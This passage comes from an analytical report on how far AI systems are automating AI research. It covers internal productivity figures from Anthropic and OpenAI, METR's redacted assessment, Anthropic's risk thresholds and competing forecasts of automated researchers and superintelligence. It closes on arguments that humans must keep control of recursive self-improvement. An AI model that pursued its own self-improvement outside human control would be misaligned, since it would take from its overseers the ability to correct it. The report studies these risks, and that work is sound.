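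Agents show the same weakness when they choose their own questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a programming agent picked questions within a broad area and produced five complete papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. In development runs, changing the one or two sentences that set the area changed the kind of research the agent produced, so people were still steering the work, perhaps more than they realized.

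The boundary between the two kinds of work can move, because once people find a good automatic measure for something, developers can train models on it. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations might become such a measure for research itself, since they spotted many of the right flaws. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. It is also unclear how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended. If most progress comes from improving scores on known measures, agents could speed it up a great deal while people still choose the directions.

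## 2026: Measurements from inside AI companies

Outsiders can test agents on research tasks, but only an AI company can see how much agents speed up its own research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on this, and Anthropic let METR study some of its internal data. The figures measure three quantities: how much code a company writes, how much research its staff get done, and how fast its models improve. All three have risen, but by very different amounts.

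### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low even for merged code, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the other lines came from automatic tools rather than people.

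The amount of code each engineer merged was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code rather than only suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A commenter objected that good engineers check what they submit, so the quality of merged code would have had to fall a long way for this to be true. That doesn't seem to have happened at Anthropic. Many of its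 staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agreed.

Even when AI writes good code, the code may not have been much needed. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on them, so it would be misleading to say that Claude saved four years of work. In a survey described in May 2026, METR asked about speed and value separately because people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. Such tasks raise the apparent gain in speed more than the gain in value.

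METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, he found that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output in all the standard economic models he used. He notes that others at METR disagree.

Eight times as much code can yield much less than eight times as much research. Suppose researchers spend a third of their time on code, however fast coding becomes. In the simplest standard model, their research output then rises by the cube root of eight, which is a factor of two. If they spend half their time on code, output rises by a factor of 2.8. If they spend a third but the new lines are only half as useful as the old ones, output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

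### Staff estimates of their own output

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Respondents estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, than they would have with no AI. They were asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra tasks. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

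By October the staff's estimates were much higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls on the company's messaging system, respondents estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Anthropic also asked 18 people the more concrete question of whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding, and only four thought it could. METR considers such answers useful but hard to turn into a measure of how much faster research is going.

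### Experiments and the choice of the next one

Anthropic tests each new model on the same research engineering task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

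The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already tuned the code behind real training runs, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's code shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

Claude also did well on a more open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem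 and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

To test judgement more directly, Anthropic searched records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

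The 64% covers only moments when the researcher had gone astray, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. That result makes it less likely that the judge preferred suggestions because they came from Claude. As a rough estimate, if every moment in a research project were of one type or the other, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher overall only if researchers went astray more than two thirds of the time.

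The improvement from 51% to 64% took about five months, though, and Claude has improved on messier work too. On the most open-ended programming tasks, its success rate, again as judged by Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days.

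In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development done by Claude with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. This share measures who directs the work, so it can't be converted into a speedup. Like the amount of code, it can also rise when agents take on extra work that people would never have done by hand.

### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

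OpenAI published its own measurements in September 2026, which Fortune (2026) called an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading company. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's researchers came to rely on agents very quickly. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time in the research organisation was less than the time people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using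 as much as $23,000 a day.

These figures measure the inputs to research, not its results. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as a full workday, and an hour in which it does a week's work counts as an eighth of a day. OpenAI also counted experiments, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since it began tracking in January 2025. But its compute supply had also grown a lot over that period, so agents were not the only reason.

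OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six stages: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, agents did more at every stage. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably over the period, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' work. Researchers now ask each other for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding regular sessions to help colleagues with their experiments.

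The agents still needed a lot of help with longer tasks. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. On METR's tests, the best public models complete much longer tasks without help, probably because those tasks are tidier than the work OpenAI's researchers need done.

OpenAI called its November follow-up *The jagged frontier* because the agents' abilities were so uneven. Udinmwen reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An average over such different tasks is a poor measure of how much faster a whole project goes. As agents take over the easier parts, people spend more of their time on the harder ones, which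 OpenAI expects to become the main bottlenecks.

Compute may become one too. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, so it restricted where researchers could run it. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments that needed compute.

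### METR's study of Anthropic

More code and more experiments matter for recursive self-improvement only if better models arrive sooner. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half people worked on it full time from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and examined the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

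Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected, including scores for unreleased models. Those scores mattered because the public sees a model only at launch, when it may already have been helping Anthropic's researchers for months. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the actual rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

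The public part of the case rests mainly on benchmark scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed, which determines how much improvement each extra point represents. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave results from 1.1 times (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 times, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

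When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The change would also be exaggerated if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025.

The later, unreleased models, however, make a lasting change more plausible. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that with only the public models, a sceptic could say that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress before and after it was normal.

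### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. It called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what caused the speedup. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason. Both could be right, because new employees and agents arrived over the same months, and nobody compared teams that used AI with teams that worked without it.

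Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

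Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. The redactions have a plausible purpose, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to every competitor. But they also mean that two and a half people's reading of one company's data now carries a lot of weight, because outsiders have few other sources. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described another report that October, on how AI companies are trying to build self-improving systems, as a rare look at the subject.

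### Why the multiples differ

Anthropic's figures for code, output and progress are far apart:

| Quantity | How Anthropic or METR measured it | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Output | Staff estimates of their own work, compared with having no AI | 4 times in March, 12 times in October |
| Progress | Pace of benchmark gains, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times |

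A researcher can write far more code without getting proportionally more research done, since coding is only part of the job. Progress also speeds up less than individual researchers do, because they share a limited supply of chips. Running more experiments may not produce more useful results.

The shortage of chips could explain most of the gap between output and progress. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute makes up about two thirds of research input at OpenAI. If the same is true at Anthropic, and staff and chips can partly replace each other as Ho and Whitfill assumed, a fourfold rise in what staff get done multiplies total research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. A 12-fold rise multiplies it by about 2.3. METR's estimate of 1.9 lies between these figures, but the inputs are so rough that this suggests only that the estimates are compatible.

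Progress that has doubled in pace may not be self-sustaining. If AI tools double the pace once and it then stays level, the company reaches each new model sooner, but the feedback loop isn't strong enough to keep accelerating progress. A single comparison between two periods can't show whether the increase happened once or is continuing.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own warning line?

Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research is reached when AI makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said that its research was significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reported. It still rated the risk as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, because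 the models had reached the top of the company's best tests.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

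In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Cotra, writing about METR's findings in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

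METR had also accepted the conclusion but not the evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey had too few people and too coarse a choice of answers, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence showed that the models of the time weren't capable enough.

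Expectations have risen quickly since then. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. About six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz.

METR's figure for progress can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because it compares the present pace with the past pace, while the threshold is based on comparing research with AI to the same research without it. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold. But that assumes AI gave no help before October 2025. If AI was already making progress 20% faster by then, the same calculation gives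 about 1.9.

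## 2025–2026: Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) forecasts an intelligence explosion through the story of OpenBrain, an invented AI company that uses its models to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 the models take over all of the company's programming. Within months they surpass its best researchers, and around the end of the year they reach superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. The story has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

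In the scenario, AI can do all the programming by early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. Someone could accept the 2027 date but expect slow progress afterwards, or expect automation only in 2040 and an intelligence explosion soon after it.

The authors later added a note saying that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2028 a 15% chance, and spreads the rest thinly over the next thirty years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen after 2028.

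### How the early predictions fared

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, estimated that real events were about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario at the end of September 2025. It noted that the predictions it assessed were the easiest to check.

The forecaster Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later gave it a lower grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) rates the pace of progress on each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 when more data came in. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, more than the $18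 billion they had predicted.

The grade for time horizons depends on the prediction used. The horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, because that curve contained an error.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average over revenue, test scores and data centres, so it is weak evidence about research itself. The speedup that AI gives to software research was well behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The predictions about China had done worse: in the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, and the group saw no sign that this had happened.

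### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

In December 2025 the group published a new model that forecast full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one had. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to expecting less help from AI before it could do all the programming. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo responded that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start and were now "a bit longer still".

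The group's main milestone was now the "automated coder", which exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because time horizons had been doubling faster than the two had assumed. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

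By August the group preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

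This date depends heavily on how much AI helps programmers today, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's lower bound was an uplift of 1.04, the smaller of the gains in METR's repeated trial. With that figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030. With the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October, it gives February 2027, although they were describing all of their work, not just programming.

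In November the forecast returned to 2027, the year in the scenario's title. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive that year unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

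The biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

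They were right to take seriously a result so unlikely under their own model. But the new date is only as reliable as METR's heavily redacted study. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. The extrapolations are also less independent than they seem, since several use figures from Anthropic.

### What people at the companies expect

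OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an internal goal in October 2025 and said the company might miss it, the Irish Examiner reported. OpenAI says it has already reached its intermediate goal of an automated research intern.

In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He has not given a date, but he expects the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development. In his view, AI progress comes mainly from computing power, with researchers discovering better algorithms along the way, so automated research is a more dramatic way of turning compute into intelligence.

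Pachocki did not think greatly speeding up AI research was necessarily the right choice for the field. He wrote that OpenAI is working towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that the core challenge is to get there while keeping people part of the process. He also thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He has seen results that outsiders haven't, but this also means they can't check his reasons.

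Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. He imagined telling a system to make a better version of itself and having it do so completely autonomously. He was also thinking of systems that generate the ideas themselves. A system might train one successor without that ability, by following a known recipe, while people still came up with most of the ideas for later generations.

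Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but considered it unlikely to come true and wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that automating all AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend.

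### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. METR researcher Thomas Kwa found that changing just one of them, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He therefore built a model with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons, and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

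The central quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. It depends on effective compute, X:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (X ÷ H)^v

H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v describes how easily more capable AI turns into more automation. Suppose AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026, so the left-hand side was 0.5. When AI can do 99% of them, it is 99, which is 198 times as high. If v is 1/3, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 198³, or nearly eight million. Kwa assumed that software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI reaches 99% a little over six years later, in early 2032. If v is 1/2, it takes about four years.

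The full model also includes the speedup from automation and slower growth in compute after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032 or slightly earlier. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact year.

Kwa made several of his model's assumptions deliberately conservative. In the model, AI never does 100% of the work, plentiful AI labour on some tasks can't make up for a shortage of people on others, and superhuman research taste gives no extra boost. Even so, most runs have AI companies producing 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow progress or it stalls, for example because growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and companies find no new ways to spend resources on better performance.

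| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2027 as the most likely year |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Kwa at METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Median of 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Jack Clark, 2026 | A model fully trains its successor | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
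| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. A company could have an automated coder while people still chose every experiment, and an AI model could train its successor before AI could do 99% of research tasks.

### How fast progress would be afterwards

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. In August the group updated its model to include the time needed for training runs, which lowered its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. Kwa's model doesn't settle how fast takeoff would be, because it omits the extra acceleration that superhuman research taste might bring.

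Cotra (2026) gives the fastest estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She started from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which AI did not speed up, so software must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If experiments matter as much as labour, that would require a four- to ninefold speedup in labour. Allowing for ideas having become harder to find, she guessed that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If that effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

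Whether AI progress compounds depends on r. Estimates of r fall both above and below the threshold for compounding, so automating AI research in 2027 might only make progress faster but steady.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours, about what a person works in a year, would take 6.2 more doublings. That would take 22 months at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or 43 months at one every seven months, the rate METR originally found for 2019 to 2025.

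| Time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | September 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Neither date in the last row is a forecast of full automation, because a model with a horizon of 2,000 hours still fails half of the year-long tasks. If the success curve has the simple form with b equal to 1, succeeding at 99% of them would require a horizon 99 times longer, which would take another two years even at the faster rate.

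A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tests, horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The same model's horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on the second, a difference of between five and six doublings.

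Nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be long enough to automate research. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required from three years to one year after seeing a single new model. The trend could also speed up as AI does more of the research, or slow down if compute grows more slowly. Even a very long horizon on METR's well-specified tasks would not show that a model can decide what to work on.

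### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might hinder this, whether companies would release such systems and what governments should do.

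Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. They disagreed more about how hard that would be to achieve. Most company researchers saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Each group had an explanation for the other's view. One company researcher said that people inside the labs had watched one objection after another prove false. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. People who believe strongly in fast progress are also more likely to join a leading company, so views there may partly reflect who applies.

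Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate as many as anyone wants. When asked what would change their minds, several mentioned METR's time horizons, which they put at one or two hours at the time. One participant suggested watching for a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. The best models could reach that early in 2027.

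The counts are not a representative poll of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also predate the coding agents of 2026.

### Why the evidence may not settle it in advance

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automating AI research, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different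 ideas of how research works.

Toner and colleagues describe four scenarios. In an explosion, AI does more and more of the research, and the boost it provides grows from 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold as each bottleneck disappears. In a fizzle, AI's share of the research also grows, but the results are too small to keep capabilities rising. In the Amdahl's law scenario, people still do some of the tasks, and those tasks limit the overall pace. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

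If AI can do 90% of today's research tasks next year, that will fit all four pictures. The last 10% might follow within months, the returns might already be falling, the remaining tasks might be a different kind of work, or people might have moved on to tasks that nobody had counted. Their predictions clearly differ only near the end, when there may be little time left to respond.

At the workshop, people who expected slow progress could point out that models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, and those who expected fast progress could answer that better software would soon fix this. A year later, Pachocki wrote that models could operate computers and graphical interfaces, so that obstacle has largely gone. People who expect slow progress can still argue that AI has learned only the easy tasks so far and that the next obstacle will last longer.

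Toner and colleagues still want companies to publish more data. For example, the share of compute that goes to experiments designed by AI would show how far a company trusts its models' judgement. They knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting research strategy, and warned that evidence about these skills might appear only shortly before full automation. Shadow evaluations have since begun to provide some of that evidence.

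### The case for later, or never

The main argument for a late date is that larger models and longer training may not produce research taste. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, a doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, so there is little to train on. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Lambert makes a similar point about the last few per cent of quality, and the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly because they made poor choices. Pachocki also accepts that current methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others.

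The AI Futures Project mentions some evidence against this doubt. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste. But those tests had checkable answers, and the doubt is about cases where nobody can check the answer for a year. A company might also need less taste if it can try many more ideas. One professor in the interviews expected that, given enough compute, AI would automate a doctoral student's work by searching through a huge number of possible designs.

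Another reason to expect later dates is that real work is messier than tests. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code changes that had passed automatic tests. But a constant gap between tests and real work only postpones the date. If horizons on a company's internal tasks are two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, as Redwood Research estimates, they reach any given length four to six months later at the current rate of doubling. Redwood Research saw no sign that this gap was growing rapidly. The delay would be much longer if some tasks did not follow the same trend.

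The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because companies, professions and public institutions have to change how they work before they benefit much. Toner and colleagues adapted their charts of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from Kapoor, and people keep a central role in research in both.

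The argument that slow adoption will delay automation is stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies. Researchers at AI companies use new models before the public can, know the models' strengths and weaknesses, and can build tools around them. An AI company could therefore automate its research before hospitals and law firms had changed much. Toner and colleagues think this delay between AI companies and the rest of the economy could give governments time to act.

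The best argument that AI research will never be fully automated is that people might always find new tasks where they can add something useful. Kwa's model suggests that this might matter less than it seems, because research output in the model rises several hundredfold without full automation. But the model doesn't include new tasks, so its result depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks faster than people find new ones.

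### Questions that divide the camps

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research today range from almost nothing to 12-fold. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, this difference alone shifts the predicted arrival of the automated coder by about three years. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial that could narrow the range.

Lifland and colleagues expect Anthropic's doubled pace to keep rising. If METR repeated its study in mid-2027 and found the pace still about twice the old one, their forecast would look much too early.

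The camps also disagree about whether research taste improves along with AI's other abilities or needs a new method. New shadow evaluations with stronger models would test this fairly directly. Companies could also record how their researchers spend their time each year, to see whether people run out of useful work as AI takes over their tasks.

Finally, forecasters differ on how well skill at AI research transfers to other fields. Some of the CSET participants thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected such a system to need a lot of new data and slow trial and error in each field. If the second group is right, an AI company could automate all of its research in 2028 and people outside the company might not notice much difference for years.

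## 2023–2026: The argument that humans must keep control

If AI systems may take over AI research within a few years, people have to decide soon what conditions to set. Many researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, argue that recursive self-improvement will go well only if humans keep control of it throughout. In 1965, Good set a similar condition, though he expected the machine itself to tell people how to meet it.

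The words "only if" make control a necessary condition. Someone who accepts the claim can still think that people might keep control and use it badly, but not that self-improvement could go well without control. In a weaker version of the claim, which is much easier to defend, self-improvement without control might turn out well, but nobody would have good reason to expect it to.

### From Beijing to Microsoft

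In an interview with Marketplace (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, said that people should be able to slow or stop a technology at any point in its development or use. He called this containment and thought achieving it would be the big challenge of the next few decades.

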